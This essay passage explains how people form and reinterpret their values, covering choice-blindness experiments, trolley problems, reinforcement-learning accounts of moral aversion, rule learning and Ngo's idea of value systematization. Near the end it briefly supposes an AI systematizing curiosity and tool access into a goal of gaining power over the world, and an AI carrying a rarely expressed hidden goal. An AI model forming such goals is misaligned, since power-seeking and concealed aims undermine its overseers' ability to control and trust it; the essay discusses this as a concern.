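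Similar tricks have worked on voters. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's survey answers during a Swedish election campaign to favor the opposing political camp, and participants detected no more than 22 percent of the changes. Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, asked 136 people at the first presidential debate of 2016 and on the streets of New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on various character traits, then made most of their answers more moderate. When asked to explain these answers, 94 percent accepted them as their own.

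### A week later

An opinion that someone briefly defends may not last, so Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether changes in opinion persist in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. They ran the experiment twice at Lund University, with 140 participants and then 232. Participants marked their agreement with 12 political statements on a tablet, on a scale from 0 to 100. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half of the participants only had to say what the displayed answer was, while the others also had to explain it. Everyone rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

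In both experiments, participants accepted about half of the altered answers. The table gives the share of later answers that fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from the person's original answer.

| What happened to the answer | Minutes later (first / second experiment) | A week later (first / second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the person accepted it | 73% / 67% | 41% / 47% |
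| Altered, and the person corrected it | 10% / 6% | 10% / 8% |
| Not altered | 11% / 13% | 12% / 17% |

The first row exaggerates the trick's effect, because people tended to accept alterations to opinions they were less sure of, and such opinions may drift anyway. A fairer comparison includes all the altered answers, even those people corrected, since the tablet picked at random which answers to alter. Minutes later, these opinions had moved 12 or 13 points further towards the false answer than the unaltered ones had. After a week, the average difference had shrunk to a small one, about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

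Strandberg and colleagues also report that explaining an altered answer strengthened its effect. Among people who accepted the alteration, those who gave reasons shifted about 10 points more than those who only read the answer out, which fits the result for the essay writers. However, people asked to explain their answers also corrected somewhat more of the alterations, so those who accepted them may have been less committed to begin with. Across all the altered answers, giving reasons made no statistically clear difference. People who accepted an alteration also didn't shift more if they talked for longer.

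Evidence of lasting change is weaker for other kinds of preference. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, studied choices between faces. Strandberg and colleagues report that Taya's team found a shift in preference shortly after the swap but none a week later. People who accept a false political answer may also remember it as their own and repeat it to be consistent, which would look the same on a questionnaire as a change of mind.

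### Paying for poetry

A question can shape a preference even if nobody falsifies the answer. In *Tom Sawyer*, Tom has to whitewash his aunt's fence, and he makes the chore seem such a rare privilege that his friends pay to take a turn. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, tried to reproduce this with poetry. They told 146 Berkeley students that their professor, Ariely, would read from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass* for 15 minutes. They asked 75 of the students whether they would pay $2 to listen, and the other 71 whether they would listen if they were paid $2. Only 3 percent of the first group said they would pay, while 59 percent of the second said they would come for the money.

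The researchers then told everyone that the reading was free. Of the students who had first considered paying, 35 percent wanted to attend, compared with 8 percent of those who had first considered being paid.

In a second experiment, 164 MIT students answered one of the same two kinds of question and then put a price on one, three and six minutes of poetry. Students who had considered paying offered more for longer readings, and students who had considered being paid demanded more. Each group answered as if they knew their own tastes. But Ariely and colleagues had asked the first group what they would pay and the second what they would accept, which made it hard for students in the first group to reply that they would want to be paid.

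The third experiment removed this difficulty. The professor first read the poem aloud for about a minute, so that the 81 students knew what was on offer. Both opening questions were on the same sheet, and the last digit of a student's social security number determined which one they answered, so it was obvious that the choice was random and gave no hint about the reading. Everyone filled in the same list of prices, which ran from receiving $10 to paying $10. The opening question still strongly affected their answers. Among students who had considered paying, 49 percent would go for free, compared with 9 percent of those who had considered being paid. On average, the first group wanted $1.13 to attend and the second wanted $4.46.

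On average, neither group thought the reading was worth attending without compensation. About half of the students would have stayed away from a free reading whichever question they answered. The question seems to have determined the response of students who might have answered either way, and Ariely and colleagues say they deliberately chose a somewhat ambiguous experience. They add that people may be even less able to judge marriage, emigration and the choice of a job, because these involve such mixed experiences.

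An arbitrary starting point is hard to detect when the choices that follow from it are consistent. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, students first considered buying a bottle of wine at a price taken from the last two digits of their social security number. Students with the highest numbers were later willing to pay an average of $27.91 for a Côtes du Rhône, and those with the lowest, $8.64. Yet everyone offered more for a better bottle than for the ordinary one, so an economist who saw only one student's prices would find nothing wrong with them. The size of these effects is uncertain, however. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated a related experiment, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much weaker effect of the arbitrary number.

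### Useful fictions

Cushman argues that people can benefit from believing the reasons they often invent for what they have done. This would not help someone who wanted a biscuit from the kitchen, wandered into the living room by mistake, and then concluded that they had never wanted a biscuit. They would only be adding a second error to the first. But a lot of behaviour comes neither from reasoning nor from mistakes. Instincts, habits and social norms also guide people, and natural selection, reward and cultural evolution have shaped these to work fairly well. They contain information that a person's conscious beliefs and desires may lack.

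A woman who doesn't know that some snakes are venomous may still recoil from one by instinct, without any belief or desire causing her to do so. If she then invents a belief or desire that would have made recoiling sensible, such as the belief that snakes are dangerous, she has learned something true and can use it when she plans a camping trip. In Fiji, norms forbid pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood, most of which is toxic. A mother who obeys the norm without knowing this could conclude that the seafood is dangerous, and then also keep it away from her baby and sick relatives. She would be wrong about a few species, because the taboo also covers some harmless ones that are related to the toxic ones.

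The woman could also explain her recoil by supposing that snakes shoot crossbows. Cushman answers this with Bayes' rule, according to which the probability of an explanation B after an act is proportional to how well B predicts the act multiplied by how plausible B was beforehand:

P(B | act) ∝ P(act | B) × P(B).

Venom and crossbows predict the recoil equally well, so she chooses between them by prior plausibility, and she knows that animals can't use crossbows. This method works better for beliefs than for desires. Cushman says that she might instead adopt a general desire to be far from snakes, and that this would be useful too. But, as with spiders, the belief and the desire lead to different behavior when the animal is harmless, and nothing she knows about snakes makes one of them more plausible as an account of what she wants. Her other desires might help her choose. For example, if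 she hopes to become a zoologist, she has a reason to prefer the belief.

Habits are a harder case for the theory, because habits and reasoning both draw on the same experience. Someone who has got used to flipping a light switch already knows that it turns on the light, so they learn nothing by interpreting the habit. Cushman replies that people forget. A diner may remember disliking a restaurant but not why, and can work backwards from their reluctance to go back to a likely reason.

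The strongest objection, which Thomas and Sarnecka make in a commentary on the paper, is that rationalization sometimes improves people's decisions by making their beliefs *less* accurate. They had earlier studied something similar with Kyle Stanford in *No Child Left Alone* (2016). Participants estimated that a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had left on purpose than if an accident had kept the parent away, although the child's situation was the same. Exaggerating the danger may help enforce a norm against leaving children alone, but it gives people a false belief about how much danger there is. If this is common, the usefulness of a rationalization is no guide to whether it is true or reveals what the norm or instinct was tracking.

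*Letting rationalizations out of the box* (2020), another commentary, objects that Cushman neglects the role of other people. This matters for the experiments too, because nobody in the park would have defended email surveillance that afternoon if a researcher hadn't asked them why they supported it.

### After a good deed

People who have done something generous sometimes do less afterwards, which psychologists call *moral licensing*. If people simply inferred their values from their conduct, they should instead see themselves as generous and go on to do more. In *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (2009), Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin asked people to write a story about themselves using either flattering words, such as "generous", or unflattering ones, such as "greedy", and then invited them to give to charity. Those who had used flattering words gave $1.07 on average, and the others gave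 $5.30.

Irene Blanken and colleagues failed three times to replicate results from that paper. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 91 studies, Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg did find a licensing effect of about a third of a standard deviation, but the effect was larger in published studies than in unpublished ones. This suggests that journals favoured positive results and that the true effect is smaller than the estimate.

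Even a small effect would be hard for a simple version of self-perception to explain. A man who gives to a beggar in the morning can conclude that he cares about the poor, or that he wanted to do his share and has now done it. Both conclusions fit the gift, but only the first gives him a reason to give again when he meets a second beggar in the afternoon. If a passer-by calls him generous, that may affect which conclusion he draws.

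### Opinions and terminal values

Most of the opinions in these experiments are not terminal values. People usually oppose email surveillance to protect privacy or freedom and favour it to prevent attacks, and many care about all of these. A woman who defends surveillance ten minutes after rejecting it may be drawing on a concern for safety that she had all along, without any change in what she wants for its own sake. The same is true of opinions on one of the proposals in the Lund experiments, that the state should take over schools from local councils.

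The general principles in the park come closer. One was that being moral means following society's rules rather than weighing the consequences of one's actions, and the trick reversed it. Participants missed reversals of this principle about as often as reversals of the others. Someone who accepts the reversed version has at least endorsed a different account of what matters. But Hall and colleagues didn't test whether anyone then broke a rule to get a better result, and they revealed the trick before anyone had much chance to.

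A mark on a questionnaire is also much easier to falsify than a long record of conduct. Another statement in the park was about sheltering immigrants whom the government had ordered to leave. A man who had hidden such people in his attic for twenty years would hardly believe a questionnaire on which he seemed to call this deplorable. He might still be unsure whether he did it out of compassion, religious duty or dislike of the government. If a journalist asked him why he cared so much about refugees, he might well accept compassion as his motive and never consider the other two.

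## The aversion to killing, read as a rule or as a concern for results

The man who hid refugees had twenty years of unusual conduct to explain. Most people's record on killing is just as consistent but much less informative, because they have never killed anyone or come close. They only know that they shrink from the idea. In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis uses this aversion to show how much an interpretation can change what someone is able to do. One person shies away from murder and doesn't ask why. Another decides she shies away from it because she dislikes people dying. She then tries to minimize the number of people killed, and can do things she couldn't do before, such as killing a serial killer.

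Ruthenis calls the first person a deontologist and the second a utilitarian. *Deontological* views hold that some acts are forbidden or required whatever their results. *Consequentialist* views hold that acts are right or wrong only because of their results. Utilitarianism, the best-known of these, looks at everyone's welfare. Ruthenis suggests that deontologists are people who stop combining their heuristics at some point and accept that their decisions will be less coherent. The rule against killing is still an interpretation of the urge, although this account makes it sound like the urge itself. The rule forbids sending someone poisoned chocolates, for example, which might not make anyone flinch.

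A third reading is that she wants not to be a killer. This is a concern for results, but only for how her own life turns out. Ruthenis's own description can also be read in two ways, because disliking deaths is different from disliking killings. If she minds deaths of every kind, she could probably prevent more of them by paying for malaria nets than by hunting murderers.

### The lever and the footbridge

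Philosophers separate these readings with the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the lever version, a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone in front of it.

| Situation | She thinks killing is forbidden | She wants fewer people to die | She wants not to be a killer |
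|---|---|---|---|
| A serial killer will strike again unless she kills him | Refuses | Kills him | Refuses |
| Lever | Refuses, if diverting a trolley counts as killing | Pulls it | Refuses, if she would see herself as a killer afterwards |
| Footbridge | Refuses | Pushes | Refuses |
| A bomb she planted yesterday will kill five people unless she kills one person now | Refuses | Kills the one | Kills the one, or has no preference |

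The two trolley cases don't distinguish the rule from the wish not to be a killer, so the last row adds a case that does. If she wants to have killed as few people as possible, killing one is better than killing five. But if she cares only about whether she is a killer at all, she will be a killer either way.

Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, reports that a large majority of people would sacrifice one person for five in the lever case, but only a small minority would in the footbridge case. Neither a simple wish for fewer deaths nor a rule against all killing explains the difference. The wish would favour pushing the person off the footbridge, and the rule would forbid pulling the lever, unless diverting a trolley doesn't count as killing.

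The answers fit a narrower rule better. People judge a harm more severely when someone inflicts it with their own bodily force, and when it is a means to an end rather than a side effect. The harm to the man on the footbridge is a means because his body has to stop the trolley, while the harm to the man on the side track is a side effect because the five would survive even if he jumped clear. Cushman cites a finding that the distinction between means and side effects accounts for about half of the gap between the two cases.

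### What the habit attaches to

The aversion may already lean towards one of these readings before anyone reflects on it. Cushman distinguishes values attached to actions from values attached to expected outcomes. He bases the distinction on two kinds of algorithm from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and programs learn from reward and punishment.

A *model-based* learner has a picture of what leads to what. It works out the likely results of each option and picks the best option, as in Yudkowsky's formula for expected utility. A *model-free* learner has no such picture. It stores a number for each action in each situation, based on how well that action has gone before, and picks the action with the highest number. After each attempt, it moves the number part of the way towards the reward it received. In Cushman's example, an action with a stored number of 1.3 brings a reward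 of 2.0, and the learner raises the number to 1.5.

The model-free learner also treats the chance to take a highly valued action as if it were a reward. Value therefore spreads backwards along a chain of actions. If pressing a lever brings food, pressing the lever gains value, and then so does walking over to it. The learner takes the right steps without any information about where they lead.

Researchers can tell the two kinds of learning apart by making the reward worthless, much as in the experiments Allport cited, where rats kept up a habit after they had eaten. Under some conditions a well-fed rat goes back to pressing a lever it learned to press for food, as a model-free learner would, but under others it behaves more like a model-based learner. Rats therefore seem to have both systems, and Cushman argues that people do too.

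On this account, people are averse to pushing others because past pushes usually made someone cry or got the pusher punished, which gave pushing a negative value. Pulling a lever has no such history. The value depends on the situation as well as the movement, so swinging a hammer at a shin feels wrong but swinging it at a nail feels fine. Cushman predicted, though he had no data yet, that people would think it worse to push someone with their hands than with their buttocks, even with equal contact and force, because people usually push with their hands.

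The same kind of learning could explain why it matters to people whether a harm is a means to an end. Cushman argues that model-free learning can also attach values to the choice of a subgoal. To stop the trolley with a man's body, the bystander has to adopt the subgoal of harming him, which has turned out badly in the past, while the subgoal of diverting a trolley has not. Model-free learning also associates punishment more readily with actions than with inaction, which would help explain why people think it worse to give someone a fatal poison than to withhold the antidote.

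A habit learned in this way would resemble a deontologist's rule. In *Models of morality*, Crockett (2013) also compares deontology to model-free learning and consequentialism to model-based learning. The match isn't exact because, as Cushman concedes, either kind of learner could have rewards defined over actions or over outcomes.

The woman's aversion to killing doesn't show that she should adopt the rule, because a habit that attaches to actions can still be learned from their outcomes. Cushman discusses the psychologist James Blair's theory that children naturally dislike seeing others in distress and so come to dislike the acts that cause it. A type of act triggers her aversion, but she learned it from people getting hurt. She may also have learned it from being punished herself, and nobody would want to base a morality on that.

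### Pretending to kill

Cushman, Gray and colleagues, in *Simulating Murder* (2012), tested whether people can find an act aversive even when they know it will harm nobody. They measured total peripheral resistance, which is mean arterial pressure divided by cardiac output and multiplied by 80. It rises when blood vessels narrow, as they tend to do under threat.

They recruited 108 people and divided them into three groups. One group performed five pretend attacks on a research assistant:

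- hitting his shin with a hammer, with a plastic pipe in place of the leg
- smashing a rubber hand with a rock
- firing a replica handgun into his face
- drawing a rubber knife across his throat
- smacking a realistic baby doll against a table

A second group watched someone else do these things. A third made similar movements for harmless purposes, such as hammering an imaginary nail or cutting a cardboard loaf. The experimenter explained each action beforehand, told the first two groups that it was only pretend, and gave everyone a minute to think about it.

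| Average change in peripheral resistance | Before the action | After the action |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend harm | +75 | +47 |
| Watched pretend harm | +34 | +10 |
| Performed harmless actions | +29 | −28 |

Even while people waited for the first action, resistance rose by about 90 in those who would perform the harm and by about 30 in each of the other groups.

A person who disliked only the injury would have no reason to tense up when hitting a rubber hand with a rock. If the scene made her imagine a real injury, she should have tensed up just as much when someone else did it. A wish for fewer deaths therefore explains this reaction poorly. The wish not to be a killer explains it better, since someone might hate to see herself pointing a gun at a man's face even in play. The experiment doesn't distinguish this wish from a rule against the act, because it compared reactions to actions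 with reactions to outcomes.

The evidence is fairly thin. Equipment failures, errors and implausible readings removed 33 people from the physiological analysis, and the difference between performing and watching was barely statistically significant. On a questionnaire, performers and watchers reported feeling about equally bad. Performers might also reasonably have worried about missing the pipe when swinging a hammer at a stranger's leg.

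An earlier experiment in the same paper linked the bodily reaction to moral judgment. Another 108 people counted backwards in sevens under pressure, then rated how acceptable it would be to push someone out of a sinking lifeboat to save the rest. Among the 51 with usable data, those whose resistance rose more during the counting found the pushing less acceptable, with a correlation of −0.31. Their yes-or-no answers showed no such relationship. Because the counting involved no harm to anyone, the correlation might reflect general nervousness more than an aversion to harmful acts.

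Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) tried to separate the two sources of feeling more directly. As Cushman describes the experiments, people rated how upset they would be by harmless actions, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and by harms to someone else, such as a football player breaking his leg. Being upset by the actions strongly predicted that a person would condemn sacrificing one person to save many, even when the two tasks were two years apart. Being upset by the harms predicted this weakly or not at all.

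Cushman and colleagues point out that an aversion to acts may not stop people from causing serious harm. Signing a torture order or pressing the button that releases a bomb involves no motion that resembles an attack, so it may set off no aversion. Someone guided only by that aversion could sign the order calmly. Someone who has turned the aversion into a rule against killing has a reason to refuse to press the button, and so does someone who wants fewer people to die.

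### Learning a rule from examples

Most children learn that killing is wrong because adults tell them, without having to hurt anyone. The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that children learn moral rules largely from such instruction, and that their habit of reading the rules narrowly can be good statistical reasoning. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) bases the claim about narrow reading on the *size principle*, which researchers had already used to explain how people learn words.

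Suppose adults pick their examples at random from the cases that a rule covers. If the rule covers k kinds of case, each kind has a probability of 1/k of coming up, so n examples that all fit the rule have a likelihood of

(1/k)ⁿ.

A rule that covers more cases assigns less probability to each one. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates this with a friend who picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times without getting more than five. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the six-sided one is the best guess. The rolls are about 460 times as likely with six sides as with ten.

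Suppose a child considers two rules. "Don't kill" covers four kinds of case: killing by hand, with a weapon, with poison or with a trap. "Don't let anyone die" covers these and four more, such as withholding an antidote or watching someone drown. The child then hears adults condemn a strangling, a shooting and a poisoning. The likelihood of these examples is (1/4)³, or 1/64, under the narrow rule and (1/8)³, or 1/512, under the broad rule, so they favour the narrow rule by 8 to 1.

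The child's earlier beliefs matter too. If she had started out thinking the broad rule eight times as probable as the narrow one, she would now think the two equally probable. A single example of the right kind could also overturn the result. If her father is a lifeguard and she hears him condemn a colleague who watched a swimmer drown, the narrow rule cannot be a complete account of what he forbids, because it gives that example a likelihood of zero. The reading a learner can justify thus depends on the range of examples she has met, since one remark about a lifeguard is better evidence about whether she may watch someone drown than a hundred more reports of strangling.

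The principle can also explain the difference between means and side effects. May contrasts a pupil who makes a classmate cry to create a diversion with one who sets off the fire alarm and makes a classmate cry as a side effect. Intended harms are a subset of foreseen harms, so a learner who hears only about intended ones should prefer the narrower rule. Similarly, a person's own broken promises are a subset of all broken promises. A child whom adults scold only for breaking her own promises should conclude that she must keep them, and has no special reason to conclude that she must minimize promise-breaking in general.

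Experiments with invented rules support this. *Learning social rules* (2016) describes the basic design, in which people saw examples of someone breaking a rule by doing something that caused a certain outcome. They applied the rule to other acts with other outcomes, but not to people who had failed to prevent an outcome. According to *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017), one example of someone intentionally causing an outcome was enough for people to infer that the rule concerned acts.

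The size principle alone doesn't easily explain how one example could be enough, because one example favours a rule covering four cases over a rule covering eight by only 2 to 1. People must already have expected the rule to be narrow. This expectation might be innate, but Ayars and Nichols propose that people learned it as an *overhypothesis*, a belief about what rules are generally like. The philosopher Nelson Goodman, who introduced the idea, illustrated it with bags of marbles. Someone who has opened several bags and found only one colour in each can guess the contents of the next bag from a single marble.

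Ayars and Nichols tested this by changing the rules people learned first. Some participants learned three rules that prohibited allowing an outcome, and others learned three that prohibited producing one. When both groups then learned a new rule, the first group was more likely to think it also prohibited allowing the outcome. In a second experiment, three rules of this kind had more effect than one. In a third, people who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents. These experiments show that experience can shift people's expectations about rules, but not that the original expectation came from experience.

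How far this applies to real children depends on how adults choose their examples. A child gets many chances to hit her brother and very few to let him die, so her parents will mostly talk about hitting, even if they think both are wrong. She could then infer little from the absence of omissions in their examples, and 8 to 1 would be too high. May also notes that many common wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. A child who hears enough about these might come to expect broad rules.

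The examples also can't separate the rule from the wish not to be a killer. Both cover the strangling, the shooting and the poisoning, and neither is broader than the other. Parents don't discuss cases that would separate the two, such as what to do about a bomb you planted yesterday. Even a child who works out exactly what her parents forbid can still ask why they forbid it. If they say it is to keep people alive, she has a reason to care about the swimmer after all.

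### Greene's debunking argument

The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene would say that she should be suspicious of the rule. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), he argues that deontological philosophy is largely a rationalization of emotional reactions. He compares its defenders to a woman named Alice, who says she likes or dislikes the men she dates because they are witty or self-absorbed. A friend notices that she likes the very tall ones. Her explanations might still be correct, but it would be a strange coincidence if all the witty men happened to be tall.

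Greene thinks philosophers who talk about rights and duties are in Alice's position. Evolution and experience make people recoil from up-close violence, and the philosophers then find principles that match this reaction. Cushman summarizes some of the evidence. Giving people another mental task slows their utilitarian judgments, but only in cases like the footbridge. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region that helps bring feeling into decisions, give fewer deontological answers in these cases.

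Greene then argues that physical closeness doesn't matter morally, so judgments that depend on it deserve less trust. Arguments of this type challenge the grounds for a judgment without trying to prove it false. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate this with a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discovers that someone gave them a pill to make them believe it. The belief could still be true (one species of baobab is native there), but the person no longer has grounds for holding it.

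Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the brain scans add nothing to this argument. It depends entirely on the premise that closeness doesn't matter morally, and Greene can only get that from moral intuition, which deontologists rely on too. Berker also denied that up-close harms are the same as the harms deontologists forbid. In a case he took from the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people sit on a giant turntable in the trolley's path. A bystander can save them by pushing the turntable round, but it will crush someone standing beside it. This is about as physical as pushing someone off the footbridge, yet it seems acceptable to many people.

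Guy Kahane objects in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) that the argument proves too much. Evolution also explains why people think pain is bad and why they care about others at all. If an evolutionary origin discredits the rule against killing, it should equally discredit the concern for five lives over one. Dale and Saad cite Kahane and Berker for the complaint that such arguments overgeneralize, and call the arguments' standing extremely controversial. Cushman makes the related psychological point that the utilitarian answer needs feeling too, because knowing that five is more than one doesn't move anybody to pull a lever unless they also care about the lives.

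There is also evidence that strong emotion isn't necessary. Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, gave people versions of the two trolley cases in which the possible victims were teacups, which removed most of the emotional force. People still judged the two cases differently. This suggests that they were applying a rule, which the size principle could explain without any horror of violence. For this reason, May sees Nichols's account as a defence of common morality, but the defence is limited because a child can learn from good statistics what adults forbid without learning whether they are right to forbid it.

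Greene's version of the argument in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014) avoids some of these problems. He recommends relying less on automatic reactions when a moral problem is unfamiliar, because neither evolution nor experience has fitted them to it. This is plausible for the footbridge case, since few people have learned from experience what happens when you push a man in front of a trolley. But it gives no reason to distrust the aversion in the situations that trained it, which are the ones that matter for most people.

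Suppose Greene is right about the woman's rule and she gives it up. That wouldn't show that she had wanted fewer people to die all along. Her aversion to pushing could be a reaction she has no use for, like a fear of harmless spiders. To conclude that she cares about deaths, she would need other evidence, such as grief when strangers die in an earthquake.

### Restating the rule as a ranking of outcomes

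Some philosophers think the choice between rules and results is less deep than it looks, because any plausible rule can be rewritten as a preference about outcomes. They call this *consequentializing*. James Dreier set out the idea in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), and Douglas Portmore developed it in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007). It works by counting whatever matters under the rule as part of the outcome. If the rule forbids killing, an outcome in which she has killed someone is worse because she killed, as well as because someone died.

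Let D be the number of people who die and K the number whom she kills by what she does now. Her ranking of outcomes could then be

U = −D − M × K,

where M is the extra weight she gives to killing someone herself. On the footbridge, pushing scores −1 − M and standing by scores −5, so she refuses to push if M is greater than 4.

The formula covers all three readings. If M is 0, she only wants fewer deaths. If M is very large, she behaves as if killing were forbidden. If M is large and K counts the people she kills over her whole life, she wants not to be a killer, at least in the version where fewer victims are better. On this last reading, killing one person now in the bomb case scores −1 − M and letting the bomb go off scores −5 − 5M, so she kills the one.

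Rewriting the rule therefore does not reduce the differences between the readings. They still differ on what someone who planted a bomb should do, and the difference now appears in the value of M or the definition of K. The rewriting does show that someone can care about outcomes and still be unwilling to push. A rule and an exact restatement of it always require the same acts, so they are not rivals.

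Portmore thinks the restatement is more than a change of notation because it keeps the attractive idea that bringing about the best available outcome is never wrong, while agreeing with ordinary judgments about the footbridge. A deontologist could answer that the outcome ranks low only because the act was wrong, so the ranking can't explain why it was wrong. Campbell Brown argues in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that not every theory can be rewritten as consequentialist if "consequentialism" is to mean anything definite. His definition requires one ranking for everybody, which excludes the values of a woman who gives special weight to killings she commits herself. It also requires that some available act always be permissible, which excludes the values of a person whose rules can conflict so that every option is wrong.

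The rewriting also raises the question of how large M should be, which she could avoid while she had only a rule. If M is 1,000, she will push the man to save 1,002 people. If M is infinite, she will never push him, but she also can't drive to the shops, because even a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian would outweigh everything else. She can't learn M from examples of murder, because a murderer isn't usually saving anybody. She would have to learn it from cases in which someone killed to prevent deaths and other people judged whether the killer had saved enough lives. A police marksman may know several such cases, but most people know them only from films.

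## A rule against lying that conflicts with other rules

Everyday rules conflict far more often than the rule against killing does, and a conflict can make someone ask what the rules were for. Suppose a woman grew up with three habits that she now states as "do not lie", "keep promises" and "protect friends". Her friend Maya has left a violent husband, is staying in her spare room, and has made her promise not to call the police. The husband comes to the door and asks whether his wife is there. If the woman refuses to answer, he will guess that she is.

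Each of her options breaks exactly one rule. She can say that Maya isn't there, which is a lie. She can admit that Maya is there, which fails to protect Maya. Or she can call the police, which would drive him away but break her promise. Her rules had never clashed before, so nothing she has done shows which matters most to her.

### Ranking, exceptions and replacement

She could rank the rules and always follow the higher one when they conflict. Three rules can be ranked in six orders, but at the door she will break whichever rule she ranks last, so the six orders lead to only three acts. If she lies, honesty must come last, but we still don't know whether she puts promises above friends. We might find out if she had promised to drive a colleague to the airport and Maya rang from a hospital.

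She could also keep the rule against lying and add an exception to it. She might exempt lies to violent people, or lies to anyone who has no right to an answer. Either exception lets her lie to the husband, but only the second lets her lie to a harmless, nosy neighbour who asks who is sleeping in the spare room. The number of exceptions can also grow quickly as she adds rules, because three rules can clash in three pairs and ten rules in 45, and a single pair may need several exceptions.

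Or she could replace all three rules. Lies, broken promises and abandoned friends usually hurt somebody, so she might decide that she had cared about people's welfare all along. She would then lie to the husband without feeling torn, because she would see honesty as only a means to that end. This interpretation fits her past if her honesty had never done much harm. But she could also conclude that she wants to be someone her friends can rely on, which fits her past if the people she might have lied to were mostly friends.

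| What she settles on | The police ask about a friend who cheats customers | A friend asks if her dull novel, already printed, is any good | She promised to help a friend move, but could raise money for a hospital that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ranking with honesty last | Lies | Lies | Helps her friend |
| An exception for violent people | Tells the truth | Tells the truth | Helps her friend |
| Everyone's welfare | Tells the truth, if the cheating would continue | Lies, if the truth would only hurt | Raises money, if that does more good |
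| Being someone her friends can rely on | Lies | Tells the truth | Helps her friend |

All four would have her lie to the husband.

### Simplicity and conservatism

Replacing the rules with welfare fits the process that Richard Ngo describes in *Value systematization*, where simpler, broader values absorb earlier ones. He models the idea on science, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. Just as scientists balance simplicity against fit with the data, people revising their values balance it against keeping their existing values and goals, which Ngo calls *conservatism*. He calls simplicity and conservatism "meta-values", and they are meta-preferences, like the woman's wish that she didn't fear spiders.

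Utilitarianism is Ngo's clearest example. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but end up caring mainly about one thing, which gives them clear answers where their earlier views gave none. They also have to accept many conclusions that other people find repugnant, so Ngo thinks utilitarianism attracts mostly people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. Other changes require people to give up less, such as extending concern for their family to strangers, or turning a childhood wish to win games into a wish for large achievements. One commenter thought utilitarianism fails as a systematization because it gives up too much, and compared it to the theory that the universe is an infinitely big jumble of random stuff, which is very simple but makes terrible predictions.

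The woman might give up her honesty, among other things. Ngo describes someone who strongly values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, and starts lying whenever it is useful. The change may not show immediately, because being honest is usually useful too. He compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election.

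Wanting less lying overall would be a different value again. Another commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that a deontologist won't tell one lie now for a 10 percent chance of preventing 20 later ones. That lie would prevent two others on average, so someone who only wanted fewer lies would tell it.

What counts as simple also depends on what a person already believes. Ngo points out that it would be bizarre to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. A nurse who often thinks about patients' welfare might find it simplest to unite the three rules under welfare, while a soldier might find loyalty simpler. Ngo gives no formula for weighing simplicity against conservatism, though philosophers have built formal models of a similar trade-off. He also doesn't claim that anyone should entirely favor one over the other.

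Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls *value concretization*. Suppose an AI learns to value acquiring resources, and its developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money now earns as much reward as valuing resources, and if money is the simpler concept, the broader value may disappear. Ngo also gives human examples, such as people who start out caring about friendship in general and come to care mostly about particular friends. If Maya were the only friend the woman had to protect for twenty years, "protect friends" might become "protect Maya".

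The two processes can work together. If a person merges all but one of their values, the remaining one adds disproportionate complexity, so dropping it simplifies the whole system a lot. A woman who has merged honesty, promises and friendship into welfare may therefore find it odd that she still wants to tend her grandmother's grave. Ngo suggests that the same might happen to an AI with a hidden goal that rarely affects what it does.

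Ngo wrote about this because he was worried about AI. An AI that values curiosity and access to more tools might systematize these values into a goal of gaining power over the world. But he expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative than people about systematizing their values, because human brains have much tighter limits on size and data and so need simple ideas more.

### The dispute over whether anything needs replacing

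Ruthenis replied in the comments on Ngo's post that he had once held almost the same view but had since moved away from it. In his earlier model, training builds in a strong drive to combine habits, because no single habit is a good guide to what the training rewards, while all of them together are a better one. He now thought this convoluted and unnecessary. If an agent wants X, Y and Z for their own sake, and discovers a simple value W that would generate all three, it still wants X, Y and Z. It might use W as a shortcut for quick decisions, but it would regularly check W against X, Y and Z. It would replace them with W only if its desire for simplicity overruled everything else it wants, and he points out that the simplest option would be to have no values at all.

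His new explanation is that people think about the world at several scales and translate their values from one scale to another. If L stands for the things a person cares about and H for the state of something larger that affects them, the translated value of H is

u′(H) = E[u(L) | H],

the average value of L to be expected given H. For example, suppose a woman cares only about Alice and Bob and assigns a value of 1 to each of them doing well. Each has a probability of 0.8 of doing well in a strong economy and 0.5 in a weak one. A strong economy is then worth 1.6 to her and a weak one 1.0, so she votes for growth. If Alice and Bob emigrate, she should lose interest in the economy.

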